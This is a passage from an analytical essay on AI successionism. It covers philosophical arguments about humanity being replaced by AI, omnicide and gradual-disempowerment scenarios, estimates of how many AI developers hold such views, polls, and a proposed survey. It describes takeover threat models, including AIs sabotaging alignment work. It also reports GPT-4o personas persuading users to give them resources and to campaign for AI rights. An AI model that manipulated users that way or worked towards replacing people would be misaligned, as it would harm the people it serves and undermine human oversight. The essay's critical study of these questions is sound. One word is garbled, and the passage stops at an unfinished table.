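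Grau is probably right about how we would react, but his reply concedes that silicon neighbours can be human in the sense that matters. If so, an AI that had grown up among people and shared their lives might also be human in that sense. Loyalty to humanity would then give us no reason to keep such an AI from inheriting the future.

### The benevolent aliens

Williams tests this loyalty by imagining aliens who are kind, reasonable and much better than us at running peaceful societies. They propose to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. He expects some humans to collaborate and others to resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity". Then he supposes that the aliens study our history and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. People who have renounced every bias towards humans might feel reluctant to go, but they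 could not be sure that their reluctance wasn't just another bias. Williams thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

Singer told Cowen that he would side with the aliens over humans if they were wiser than us, gave full weight to human interests, and had correctly concluded that a better world required removing us. Cowen said he would side with the humans. Singer replied that people can support a football team without thinking it deserves to win, but that this choice was different because everything would be at stake.

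Singer's conditions make his answer less alarming than it sounds. We could not check the aliens' calculations, and we would also have to take an AI's calculations on trust if it told us to make way. Singer also told Cowen that people who can't rely on their own calculations should sometimes follow ordinary moral rules. Although he would give way to a perfect judge, nothing he said commits him to obeying an AI that merely claims to be one.

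Williams's essay also raises some difficulty for opponents of succession. He thought we only have to decide how to treat animals, because they cannot ask us to justify ourselves. He warned that anyone who took the same attitude to intelligent aliens would have "seriously underestimated the problem". Conscious AIs could argue with us as the aliens could, so we would owe them reasons. "We are human" might be one of those reasons, but the AIs could fairly ask how much it should count.

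### The plastic forest and territoriality

Critics use the parable of the plastic forest to argue against maximising things like complexity, but it also supports loyalty to what we already have. The visitor, whom the critics call a forest successionist, treats your list of what you like about the forest as if it were the forest. He dismisses your attachment to real plants as backward and accuses you of depriving future generations of better ones.

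The visitor might add that you would keep choosing his forest once you had tried it. The critics reply that someone forced to take an addictive drug would also keep choosing the drug.

As a remedy, they propose an attitude they call territoriality. They think people are entitled to defend their own place in the world and to have goals without justifying them, and that nobody should have to prove humanity is the best possible use of its atoms before resisting replacement.

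Several readers were unconvinced, and some thought a well-designed artificial forest might really be better. One of them imagined a man fifty years from now who finds his AI companion so wise and compassionate that he lets it continue as his descendant instead of having children. The parable gives this man no reason to act differently, because he is acting out of affection for a particular being, roughly as the critics recommend, and not from a theory that complexity should be maximised.

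Another reader questioned who "we" are. He felt no closer to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs, and expected neither to share his values. He wanted to keep living himself but didn't care about continuing a lineage. Somebody asked whether he would toss a coin to choose between having a baby and having a robot. He said he didn't plan to have children and would rather spend the time working on robots, although he doubted that current robots were conscious.

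Ten thousand years is about 400 generations, and few people feel much for relatives that distant. His point therefore weakens Panickssery's argument as applied to the far future, but has little bearing on the next fifty years, when AIs would replace people alive now and their children.

The most damaging objection is that AIs could adopt territoriality too. If having a goal is reason enough to pursue it, AI developers are justified in building despite their critics, and an AI is justified in claiming the whole universe. Williams quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who wrote that a tiger is in the right when it attacks him and that he is also in the right when he strikes it down. This form of territoriality permits us to fight back but gives a bystander no reason to take our side.

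The critics could argue that everyone may defend only what they already have. That rule would forbid an AI from seizing people's homes, but one of the readers pointed out that humans could lose control gradually without anyone violating their property rights. To object to that, the critics would need a principle about how much of the world any group may acquire. They would have to justify that principle to those who want more, and "because we want it" would no longer be enough of a reason.

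### Alexander's middle position

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), published more than two years before his defence of handover, Scott Alexander tried to say which successors would be acceptable. In his first story, AIs have recognisable hopes and dreams and live peacefully alongside humans for a while, and some humans merge with them. The AIs and cyborgs then settle the galaxy. The remaining humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they prefer robots to real relationships. The AIs remember us fondly, argue about politics and make art we couldn't understand. In his second story, an unconscious paperclip maximiser kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips.

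Alexander can imagine siding with Page or with Musk, depending on which story the future resembles. He expects something in between by default. He would want successors to be conscious, and thinks erasing consciousness from the universe might be "a total loss". He would also be more willing to accept them if they were clearly separate individuals and cared about art, science and philosophy. Some of these traits might not survive competition. For example, a paperclip maximiser would study physics to build better factories but have no use for music.

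Unlike Page, Alexander doubts that humans will merge with AI in any way that matters. For about ten years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a grandmaster working with a computer could beat a computer alone. Now the human adds nothing, and Alexander expects the same to happen with other kinds of thinking.

One reader asked why art should matter if the successors were full of joy. He thought that marking them down for having no art we recognise was like looking down on people who read genre novels. Another answered that joy is only a sign that something good is happening, and compared filling the universe with nothing but joy to seeing a finger point at something and responding by making a quadrillion fingers.

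Even if the AIs had everything on his list, Alexander would have one reservation. He imagines scientists discovering that an alien fleet is on its way to kill us and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are presumably conscious, with hopes of their own. He bets that even Page would want humanity to stop them. Calling this speciesist seems to him as strange as calling Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He thinks the basic rights to life, liberty and property override such worries, and he would be most willing to accept an AI that didn't want to replace us by force. (Whether a peaceful replacement would have people's consent is a further question.)

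A reader suspected that the example of resisting an invader misleads us, because resistance usually makes sense partly as a way to deter the next invader, and after a final replacement there would be no next one. Deterrence may explain where our instinct to resist comes from, but a woman attacked by a stranger on a desert island is entitled to defend herself even if nobody will ever hear about it.

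### What a better successor could not supply

Suppose an AI civilisation did better than humanity on everything Alexander lists and anything else people might add. The dispute is over whether replacing us would still involve a loss. If the value of human life lies entirely in qualities such as happiness and understanding, a successor could have more of them, and the gain would outweigh the loss. Faggella's potentia and Singer's general good both work this way. But if some of the value belongs to particular people and what they share, a better successor couldn't supply it, just as a more talented daughter couldn't replace the one you have.

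The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a view of the second kind. He thought we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something more valuable, though that reason can be outweighed. Let *H* be the value of humanity's future measured by its qualities alone, *A* the value of the successor's future measured the same way, and *k* the extra weight we give to humanity because it is ours. Replacement is an improvement only if *A* is greater than *H* + *k*. Singer sets *k* at zero. If *H* is 100 and *k* is 200, the successor's future would have to be worth more than 300.

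A fixed *k* offers limited protection, because an AI civilisation that filled a galaxy with good lives could eventually exceed any such threshold. Someone who thinks no successor could be good enough must hold either that *k* grows with *A* or that no single scale can measure both. Most parents would probably take the second view of exchanging their children, and Panickssery seems to feel the same way about humanity. It is harder to believe that this view applies as strongly to people who might live in 10,000 years.

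People who think a list of qualities can capture the value of human life would have to know that the list was complete before they acted on it. If humanity were replaced and the list had left out something important, there might be nobody left who could notice the mistake and correct it.

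## The charge of omnicide, and whether coexistence would last

Some critics of successionism accuse its supporters of accepting omnicide, the killing of all human beings. This is a more serious charge than accepting humanity's loss, which could be terrible without being anyone's crime. Whether the charge of omnicide is fair depends on how humanity would end, and people who welcome a successor imagine very different endings.

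### Four ways humanity could end

The charge of omnicide is plainest where humans are killed. AIs, or people using them, could wipe everyone out with an engineered disease or an army of robots, and that would be omnicide however good the successors' lives were. None of the main figures whose views are being debated proposes this. Even Richard Sutton, when he said that human DNA isn't sacred, was answering a hypothetical question.

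People could also starve without anybody attacking them, if AIs bought up so much farmland for solar panels and data centres that almost nobody could afford food. Whether this counts as killing depends on who could have prevented it. A man who owns every well in a desert and locks them all has killed his neighbours. But if a million landowners each sell one field to the highest bidder, none of them has starved anyone, and most may not know that food is running short.

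Economic displacement does not have to kill anyone. People who lose their jobs also lose the power to strike or withhold taxes, so companies and governments stop depending on them. They might still live well on dividends for centuries, and Matthew Barnett hopes for something like this. But if somebody later wants their land, they will have little power to refuse, so displacement can lead to starvation or killing.

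In voluntary decline, people choose to have fewer children until nobody is left. This is the only kind of extinction that Derek Shiller's argument allows, and "omnicide" is the wrong word for it because everyone lives out a full life.

### A decline that nobody forces

Suppose that from now on every couple has one child. Each generation is half the size of the one before, so after *n* generations 8 billion people have become 8 billion/2ⁿ. Since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, humanity is down to about one person after 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. (It would probably end sooner, because the last few hundred people would struggle to find partners.)

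This birth rate is realistic. South Korean women have averaged less than one child each since 2018, and people don't generally accuse them of killing off their country's population.

The picture changes if even a few people don't join in. The last column below supposes that 1 per cent of couples have two children, just enough to replace themselves, and that their descendants do the same:

| Generations from now | Years | Everyone has one child per couple | 1 per cent of couples have two |
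|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| 10 | 300 | 7.8 million | 88 million |
| 20 | 600 | 7,600 | 80 million |
| 33 | 990 | 1 | 80 million |

A truly voluntary decline therefore ends humanity only if almost everyone takes part for a thousand years. The 80 million could shrink too, since children don't always copy their parents, but they could as easily grow. Someone who wants humanity to end, but only by free choice, has to accept that it probably won't.

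Several of the usual arguments against successionism are weaker when humanity declines slowly. In the appendix to *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit says that people alive today have no moral right to make extinction-level decisions for all future potential humans. But in a slow decline, no generation makes that decision for the next. If the 7,600 people left after 600 years changed their minds and had four children per couple, the population would return to 8 billion in twenty generations. Kulveit also warns that we understand consciousness and value so poorly that replacing humanity might destroy something we haven't noticed. That worry still applies, but people would have centuries to learn more and reconsider.

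Kulveit's appeal to our ancestors holds up better. He writes that countless generations struggled and sacrificed to get us here, and that going extinct would betray them. This argument applies whether extinction is quick or slow. But we don't normally think a woman betrays her grandparents by staying childless, even if they crossed a continent to give their family a future. Kulveit would need to explain why a choice that is permissible for each person becomes a betrayal when everyone makes it.

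Nina Panickssery and G. A. Cohen support, in different ways, the view that humanity is worth keeping because it is ours. That view applies fully even if the world empties of people slowly, because something people loved would still be lost. This gives people a reason to want children, but not a right to make others have them.

Manipulation would matter most. If companies sold AI partners designed to be more appealing than any human, and people stopped having families as a result, the low birth rate would look like a free choice but might not be one.

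### Whether replacement needs force or trickery

Kulveit argues against successionism on grounds of consent. Most people want their children to inherit the future, which successionism denies them, so the main ways to bring it about are "force or trickery", and neither makes it right.

Kulveit is surely right that forcing or tricking people into extinction would be wrong, but there are at least two other possibilities. People might honestly change their minds, or replacement might happen through many small choices made without force or deception, which is how he and his colleagues think humans could lose their influence. His phrase "main paths" leaves room for both, but he has done more to publicise the second. People could also want their children to inherit the world and be willing to let AIs inherit it with them. One reader who favours a union of humans and AIs objected to the argument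 on roughly this ground.

Torres claims that of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth, about 8.3 billion don't want AI or any other digital beings to take over. The figure is rhetorical, since it includes the people Torres criticises, but a large majority against replacement seems likely. A common answer is that people would change their minds if they understood how wonderful the future could be. Torres doubts that many would, because most people have no wish to become software or colonise galaxies, and cites an interview in which the comedian Jon Stewart flatly rejected a guest's suggestion that they would eventually agree.

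Some proposals require human agreement. Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel that change should be voluntary, and Barnett wants humans to transfer power willingly. According to Torres, *AI 2040*, the plan that Ruxandra Teslo considers the most concrete account of handover, has people willingly give all the power to AIs they have found trustworthy.

These proposals avoid the charge of force by definition, because they make succession conditional on everyone's agreement. But if Torres is right about what people want, anyone who sincerely holds such a view should oppose succession for now, and possibly for good. A supporter who keeps building the successor while waiting for everyone to agree is not treating agreement as a condition.

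How much agreement is enough depends on what people are agreeing to. Nobody can consent to another person's killing, so a referendum could not justify omnicide. Even if 99 per cent voted yes, the other 80 million people would still be murdered. A vote to let AIs govern is closer to an ordinary referendum, except that the result would be permanent. Voluntary population decline needs no vote, because people who disagree can have children.

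For consent to count, it also can't be a product of the AIs' own influence. Kulveit points out that some personas of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, persuaded users to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights. He doubts that anyone would want that model running the future. Its skill at persuasion had far outpaced any progress in moral philosophy, and he expects later systems to be far more persuasive. The same reader replied that more capable models could also be better aligned if people engineered them correctly. Perhaps they could, but we would have to know that before the vote, and a persuasive AI's claims about its own honesty would be poor evidence.

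Kulveit would rather postpone the question until people are much wiser, both individually and as a society. His critic thinks this is unrealistic, because AI improves far faster than human biology does and the founding of the United Nations in 1945 didn't end war. That is a fair point about how long humanity might need, but it doesn't mean people have already made a decision they aren't ready to make.

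### Critch's route from automation to extinction

Many of the people critics accuse have never called for human extinction and would be horrified by it. The more serious charge against them is that what they want would lead to it anyway.

Andrew Critch's definition of successionism is based on a process he calls industrial dehumanization, in which the machine economy outgrows the human one even though AI is obedient. For example, a mine run by machines supplies a smelter, which supplies a chip factory, which supplies the robots that work the mine. Farming and healthcare must compete with this loop for energy and land. The robots can also work in air that people can't breathe.

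The owners could stop this, but the minority who tolerate where it is heading would automate faster than those who hold back, and so grow richer and more powerful. Critch calls the process "effectively consensual" for that minority. The others gradually lose the power to object, without being tricked or, at first, forced, and eventually everyone dies, including the minority.

In October 2024 Critch estimated a 35 per cent chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first artificial general intelligences and die out as a result. He gave a further 50 per cent chance that humanity would survive that stage but gradually cede the Earth and die out anyway. Together these make an 85 per cent chance of extinction by about 2050. If humanity avoids the first danger, the chance that it succumbs to the second is 77 per cent (50/65). He thought the gradual process would most likely become unstoppable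 between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the decade after that.

This figure is two years old and comes from one person. Critch explained why he put it so high but gave no calculation that others could check. He asked readers to treat the estimate as a forecast they could help change.

One reader wondered why industry would get the chance to kill us slowly, since technology that advanced would let somebody kill us quickly. Critch agreed about extinctions that are over within ten years, but he was also counting slower ones. Another reader made what seems a better objection. People who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's wealth and political power, so the difficulty would be getting them to agree that it was happening and on what to do about it.

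Critch's remedy is to build up industries that care for people, so that businesses with money at stake will lobby to keep humans alive and well. He went into healthcare partly for this reason. When asked how such industries could keep their political protection if humans lost all economic, political and military power, he said they couldn't, and that humans must keep some power over machines to avoid extinction. His remedy therefore has to work before the machine economy becomes dominant.

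### Gradual disempowerment and the question of resistance

The process Kulveit and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* can happen without a minority that tolerates extinction, because competition is enough to cause it. Losses in one area also worsen losses in others. For example, people with less money have less political influence, and a government that no longer needs their taxes has less reason to protect the money they still have.

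Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous while their share of wealth and influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle even to meet basic needs. People could starve even in a booming economy. If output grows a thousandfold while their share of it falls from nearly all to 1 per cent, they will have ten times today's income. But the supply of land is fixed, and if its price also rises a thousandfold, that income will buy only a hundredth as much land as today's does. People could then buy more of what machines make cheaply, but less of whatever is scarce. New ways of growing food with less land would help, as long as they didn't need some other scarce resource.

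*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps the same route as a flowchart, from capable AI to its widespread use, then to job losses, and finally to people who cannot afford to survive. It concludes that much of the work of managing this risk would have to happen at the later stages, by controlling how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. In the land example, that would mean guaranteeing people food or land, since a guaranteed income could fall behind prices.

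In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the gradual scenarios leave out resistance. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback only where it makes matters worse. In their scenario, job losses weaken politics, which leads to more job losses, but nobody forms a movement, wins an election or destroys machines in response. He argues that the outcome depends heavily on how people interpret what is happening to them. Just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will, people might act against AI because of what they expect it to do, long before it happens.

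Jedlička calls a sudden break of this kind a "social singularity", after the "technological singularity", the supposed point at which AI development runs out of control. A social singularity would come from people anticipating that point.

His criticism makes a quiet slide into extinction less likely, but it doesn't make a safe future more likely to the same degree. Resistance might slow automation down while people still have power, or it might come late and lead to a war that they lose. Torres asks whether an attempt to hand the world to AI would cause a war, and thinks supporters of the idea have given little thought to how the transition would actually happen. (Torres offers this as a description of what might happen, and advocates nothing beyond debate and persuasion.)

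### Torres's two steps

Torres's own argument starts from a different group, people who hope to become posthuman themselves or to live alongside beings who have. Torres divides the programme into two steps. In the first, people create a new posthuman species or turn themselves into one. In the second, that species replaces humanity. Torres accepts that a person can support the first and reject the second, and calls this the coexistence view, but thinks it is hopeless in practice. The reasoning is roughly this:

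1. In a world that posthumans run, ordinary humans would be useless to them.
2. Humans would still use up finite resources that posthumans could put to purposes they preferred.
3. Posthumans would not keep anyone who was useless and in the way.
4. So humanity would soon die out.

If this is right, supporters of coexistence are unknowingly supporting something that would lead to extinction, which is a different failing from wanting extinction. A person who gives a toddler a loaded gun may not intend any harm, but hoping that nobody would get hurt doesn't excuse him.

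The third step is by far the most doubtful. People look after elderly parents, and pay to protect pandas, without expecting either to be useful. Torres also cites Eliezer Yudkowsky as arguing that there may be ethical reasons to get rid of us, since humans may be too sad in some ways to keep around. But posthumans might equally find ethical reasons to keep us, and many of them could be former humans with relatives who chose to stay human.

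The second step is true, but leaving us the Earth might take very few resources. Torres describes enthusiasts who imagine swarms of machines collecting the Sun's energy, and the Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. A civilisation that had the rest could leave us the Earth and hardly notice. That doesn't guarantee it would, since billionaires could easily house strangers and mostly don't. The point also doesn't apply to the early years, when posthumans or AIs would still be competing with us for the same planet, so Torres's argument is strongest then.

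### What would keep people alive

Supporters of coexistence have four main replies, based on trade, ownership, law and the AIs' own values, but these are less independent of one another than they seem.

Trade would protect people for as long as they had something AIs wanted to buy. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's case for AI rights depends on this, but human labour might not stay valuable enough to feed the people doing it. People could also sell or rent out what they own, as a retired couple might live off the rent from a flat. If human labour loses its value, the argument from trade would therefore depend on what people own.

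*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues at length that ownership would keep income flowing to humans even if machines did all the work, because the machines would still belong to someone. If AIs earn no wages, all the income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AIs invest it for them. If AIs do earn wages, they can copy themselves until competition pushes their pay down to the cost of running them, which leaves them nothing to save. If they somehow earn more than that, governments can tax it at over 50 per cent and give the money to people.

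The notes concede that this could leave a few people with nearly all the wealth, but humans would still hold power. Their author guesses that if alignment is solved, a future in which nobody has power is about a tenth as likely as one in which a few people have nearly all of it, or one in which misaligned AI causes a catastrophe. This matters for the charge of omnicide because an elite that kept control while everyone else starved would be in the position of the man with the wells, and could not blame the market.

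Defenders of the original argument answer that ownership protects people only if the state enforces it. This has always been true, but a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses his pension may go hungry, and after full automation everyone would be in the pensioner's position. They also doubt that formal ownership means control. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, for example, collects Britain's taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say in how the money is used. Another participant pointed out that kings noticed when they were losing power. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way peacefully with those examples in mind. If owners are like kings, they may well lose control, but they would probably notice it happening.

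Ownership therefore depends on law, and on somebody able and willing to enforce it. Laws could also reserve farmland for food, or tax machines to support people without capital. But a network of AIs might be as hard to tax as a multinational company, because it could pass off its consumption as investment or as trade between its parts. If AIs run the police, the courts and the tax office, the law will protect people only if those AIs want it to, or obey humans who do.

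*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is optimistic about this. It doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would compete until they lost everything if honest AI advisers were warning them and so few people had to agree on a deal. It also argues that half-aligned AI wouldn't last. AIs would either be good enough to help researchers align their successors better or bad enough to sabotage the work, which is the familiar danger of a takeover.

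One answer is that leaders might see the danger and accept it. A ruler might take a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting his AI do as it pleases with his domain afterwards. Once some rulers had made that bargain, the others would have to match them or fall behind. Another is that an AI can be perfectly aligned with an institution, such as a tax office, without being aligned with any of the people in it.

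Torres's third step would be false if the AIs cared about people for their own sake, even if people were useless to them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* allows for this possibility. He argues that after getting through the first dangers of advanced AI, people would still have to either keep control of systems better than them at nearly everything, or give up control and try to ensure a good result for humans. He writes that "succession doesn't automatically have to mean doom", but he thinks avoiding doom would be very hard, and hardest if people lost control by accident.

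Kind AIs would also have to compete with AIs that devoted no resources to us. Suppose both grots start with equal resources, the indifferent AIs grow by 10 per cent a year, and looking after humans reduces the kind AIs' growth rate by a hundredth. After a century the kind AIs would still have almost 48 per cent of the total, which might be plenty to protect us. If looking after humans reduced their growth rate by a tenth, their share would be 29 per cent and still falling. Kindness would last much longer if looking after people took few resources, and it would take the most while everyone still had to share the Earth.

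## How common successionist views are among AI developers

Andrew Critch describes a way humanity could go extinct even if only a minority would tolerate it, provided those people are rich or well placed. He thinks some of them already build AI. Nobody has counted them, and most of the evidence comes from people in or near the industry who have reported what others told them.

### Two guesses based on conversations

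In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch wrote that he had met "a surprising number of people" who seemed okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He estimated that they made up more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent. He had talked to hundreds of colleagues, and many had told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

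Critch talked to enough developers, but he didn't pick them at random. If he had picked 300 at random and 15 had agreed, he could have said that the true share was about 5 per cent, give or take 2.5 percentage points. He has worked on the dangers of AI since the early 2010s, so people with strong opinions about human extinction are presumably more likely to end up discussing it with him. Also, someone who says over dinner that humanity doesn't deserve to survive may only be disgusted by the news, and might answer differently if asked whether their own children should die.

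Critch expects the same share of all humans, 1 to 10 per cent, to tolerate the machine economy's growth. His talks with developers are weak evidence for this forecast of how people will behave over decades.

Ruxandra Teslo's figure is higher, but it concerns handover. By Parekh's account, she estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the labs, and a larger share of people in core roles inside them, hold some version of this view. Her estimate also seems to be based on conversations. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she published, and Parekh says she spent her first weeks there talking to people in and around the labs. She could learn in that time that a view is common in one social circle, but not what people outside it think.

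Connor Williams repeats the figure as the share of the community that "supports" handover. Supporting handover is stronger than holding some version of the view, because the views Teslo describes range from welcoming a benevolent superintelligence to being resigned to one. The lab employee who told her that AI rule was not his preferred outcome presumably holds some version of the view but hardly supports handover. Williams also calls handoverism "mainstream" among effective altruists, which could mean that most of them believe it or only that nobody is shocked to hear it.

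Teslo writes that successionism "doesn't seem like a popular or common position", although she has overheard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. Her account is compatible with Critch's estimate. If one person in fifty held the view and said so freely, someone who met 100 people at random would have an 87 per cent chance of hearing it at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), even though the view would be uncommon.

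Critch's and Teslo's figures measure different things, so it would be a mistake to add them together or to treat the later one as a correction of the earlier. Critch estimated how many developers accept everyone's death, while Teslo estimated how many people in AI safety expect or want humans to live under an AI's rule. These groups differ, since most people outside the labs don't build leading AI models and many who do build them don't work on safety. The estimates were also made two years apart. Someone may even favour handover because she is terrified of extinction, and she would count towards Teslo's figure but not Critch's.

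### The symposium in New York

Sigal Samuel reported for Vox on Daniel Faggella's September 2025 symposium, where successionists were easy to find. The guests, who met at the New York Academy of Sciences, included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that directly shape the US government's AI policy. Samuel concludes that successionism is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential.

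The guest list at Faggella's event is poor evidence of how common successionist views are in the AI industry. People also go to events to hear views they don't share, as Samuel and Brad Carson did. Carson, a former member of Congress, told the room that he wanted AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing". Faggella called him brave and said this was "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". He may have been exaggerating for effect, but if he was even roughly right, successionists are rare everywhere else, and their share of his audience would overstate their share of the AI industry.

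The audience applauded Faggella's talk loudly, but Samuel found a range of opinions among the couple of dozen people who went for drinks afterwards. Besides the transhumanists there were posthumanists, who want descendants that leave humanity behind altogether. The best evidence in her article comes from an AI company researcher who cheerfully told her that he was okay with humans not surviving, because stating a belief is stronger evidence than attending an event. Samuel's promise to name only the keynote speakers may have made him franker, but it also means that readers can't tell how senior he is.

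Attendance at Faggella's earlier gathering, in San Francisco in June 2025, sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for how many AI developers are successionists. About 100 people came, according to Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* (2025). Faggella described the event in his invitation, an extract of which is on the website of the Center for Genetics and Society, as "very much focused on posthuman transition", so the guests knew its theme. If all 100 were successionist developers, and if, purely for illustration, 20,000 people in the world develop advanced AI, the guests would make up half of one per cent of them, which is less than Critch's lowest figure. But some guests were philosophers, some were probably just curious, and most successionists may never have been invited.

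### Musk's bootloader and other public remarks

In August 2014, Elon Musk tweeted that he hoped "we're not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, a line that opens Ginevra Davis's Arena Magazine essay *The Silicon Man*. In a reply on 5 October 2026 to a user who had written that Musk was "calling it SI [superintelligence] in 2014", he called the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". He was probably alluding to the 2014 tweet, though he now treated the idea as something like a hope rather than a fear.

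Torres collects several alarmed readings of Musk's comments. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, wrote that the world's richest man was "ready to replace humans with machines". The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk's endgame was "finally clear". Dean Ball understood Musk to be claiming that we are building a successor species, though Ball works for OpenAI, which Musk had sued. Teslo is more cautious, saying Musk "seems to now have made peace with this possibility". The mildest reading is in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), which reports that Musk had recast his old warning but kept his concerns about AI safety.

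Musk called the spread of superintelligence "a" success condition, which is more than a prediction but leaves room for other conditions, such as people still being alive. His bootloader metaphor doesn't settle whether he welcomes humanity's replacement either, because a computer keeps its bootloader and uses it at every startup. Six months earlier, Musk had told a court how he sided with humans against Larry Page. A one-line response to a post about an abbreviation is weak evidence that he has since changed sides.

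Davis uses the metaphor less ambiguously. In a passage that Teslo quotes, she writes that "humans exist as an intermediary step" and then calls them a bootloader. This is clearly successionism, but she was writing as an essayist, so it is weak evidence of the engineers' views.

In 2025 an employee left xAI, Musk's AI company, after writing posts about AI replacing humanity. The timing doesn't show that the posts caused the departure. Still, colleagues who agreed with the posts might have kept quiet afterward, in which case public statements would understate how common the view is. But one person's posts can also attract so much attention that a rare opinion seems typical. A single case isn't enough to tell which effect is larger.

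Some statements by AI developers alarm people but aren't about replacing humanity. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes an interview with Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic. Lin expects nearly everyone to become permanently unemployable and dependent on welfare, and he agreed that people "should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI". He added that he lives in a bubble and won't meet those people. Many people would find this chilling, but Lin was forecasting unemployment and didn't say that humanity should be replaced.

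### What polls have asked

The most relevant poll of the public comes from the firm Blue Rose Research, which asked slightly more than 2,000 people, a representative sample of American adults, about futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo published these results in November 2026:

| What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|
| A world without work | 65% reject it, 20% welcome it, 15% are unsure |
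| Humans making all major decisions | 68% want this |
| A future run by AI | 67% view it negatively |
| Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% reject it |
| Legal rights for AI | 72% oppose them |
| A button that would stop AI from advancing | 58% would push it |
| Superintelligent AI agents | 45% want none to exist |

Handover and shared rights are therefore both unpopular in the United States, even when nobody dies. Teslo calls this a rejection of "AI gone right". The exact percentages are less reliable than the general direction. A sample of this size has a margin of error of about 2 points, yet two questions about AI running things got results 8 points apart, so the wording or the choice of answers probably made a difference. And although 59 per cent reject the idea of living under a superintelligent AI, we cannot infer that the other 41 per cent would be happy to, since some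 people must have been unsure.

None of these results measures whether Americans would accept humanity's replacement, and other polls are even less relevant. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI, but voters could oppose it because they expect to lose their jobs. Nearly three-quarters of Americans fear that AI could threaten human survival, according to *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (IBTimes, 2026). Successionists in Critch's sense also think AI threatens human survival but don't mind, so a question about the threat can't identify them.

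There is even less evidence about the people who build AI or study its risks. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how human-level AI will play out, what could go wrong and what their field should do. It found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. It also notes that many views in the field exist only in people's heads and lunchtime conversations, which helps explain why Critch and Teslo had to guess. So few interviews could easily miss a rare view. If 5 per cent of experts accepted human extinction, a random sample of 17 would have a 42 per cent chance of including none of them (0.95¹⁷).

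No published survey of AI developers seems to include a question about whether they would accept humanity's extinction or replacement. Researchers who survey the field commonly ask how likely "extinction or permanent disempowerment" is. The answers are forecasts, so they don't show what respondents want. The phrase also covers both a world where everyone is dead and one where people live comfortably under an AI's rule.

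### A survey that would separate the views

A better survey would ask developers whether they agree with several statements, each about a single future:

| Statement | What agreement would indicate |
|---|---|
| It would be acceptable if AI led to the death of every human within my lifetime. | Acceptance of extinction, as in Critch's definition |
| A world of flourishing, conscious AIs and no living humans would be as good as a flourishing human world, or better. | Experiential successionism |
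| Humans should give an AI the final say over their future, even if they could never take it back. | Support for handover |
| AIs should be able to own property and make contracts alongside humans. | Support for shared rights |

The survey would also have to ask how likely each future is. Critch's successionists both expect extinction and accept it, so identifying them would require both answers. Someone like Teslo's lab employee would say that AI rule is likely but should not happen, so the two answers would also distinguish resignation from support. Asking developers whether they would leave a project they expected to cause human extinction would help too, since a person can approve of something in the abstract but refuse to take part in it.

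Researchers would need to survey a random sample of technical staff from several AI companies and report their answers separately from those of safety researchers elsewhere. If about 5 per cent of the staff held successionist views, roughly 460 honest answers would be enough to estimate that share to within 2 percentage points.

Getting honest answers is harder, because an employee may not want their company to learn that they accept human extinction. Researchers could ask each person to toss a coin in private, say yes if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody could then tell whether a particular yes came from the coin or from the person's view. If a fraction *y* of the answers are yes, the true share is 2*y* − 1, so 52.5 per cent saying yes would imply that 5 per cent hold the view. But the coin adds so much noise that the researchers would need about 9,600 people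 to be as precise as before, and there may not be that many suitable developers willing to take part. A direct question in an anonymous survey run by outsiders is probably more practical.

Careless answers can also make a rare opinion look more common than it is. If 1 per cent of developers really accepted extinction and another 4 per cent ticked yes or no at random, about 3 per cent of the answers would be yes, three times the true share. The researchers could reduce this error by repeating the question later in the survey with the wording reversed and counting only people whose two answers are consistent.

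## Whether one label fits these positions

A developer could agree with one of those four survey statements and reject the other three, and critics might still call her a successionist. The label is fair to her only if the people it covers have something important in common. Critics most often discuss thinkers who disagree with one another about what will happen to humans and about what they themselves would permit.

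### What each position involves

In this table, "transhumanists" means people who hope to merge with machines or move their minds into computers, like the biologist whom Sigal Samuel met after the New York symposium.

| | Do humans survive? | Do humans keep control? | Is consent required? | Is replacement good, or only expected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
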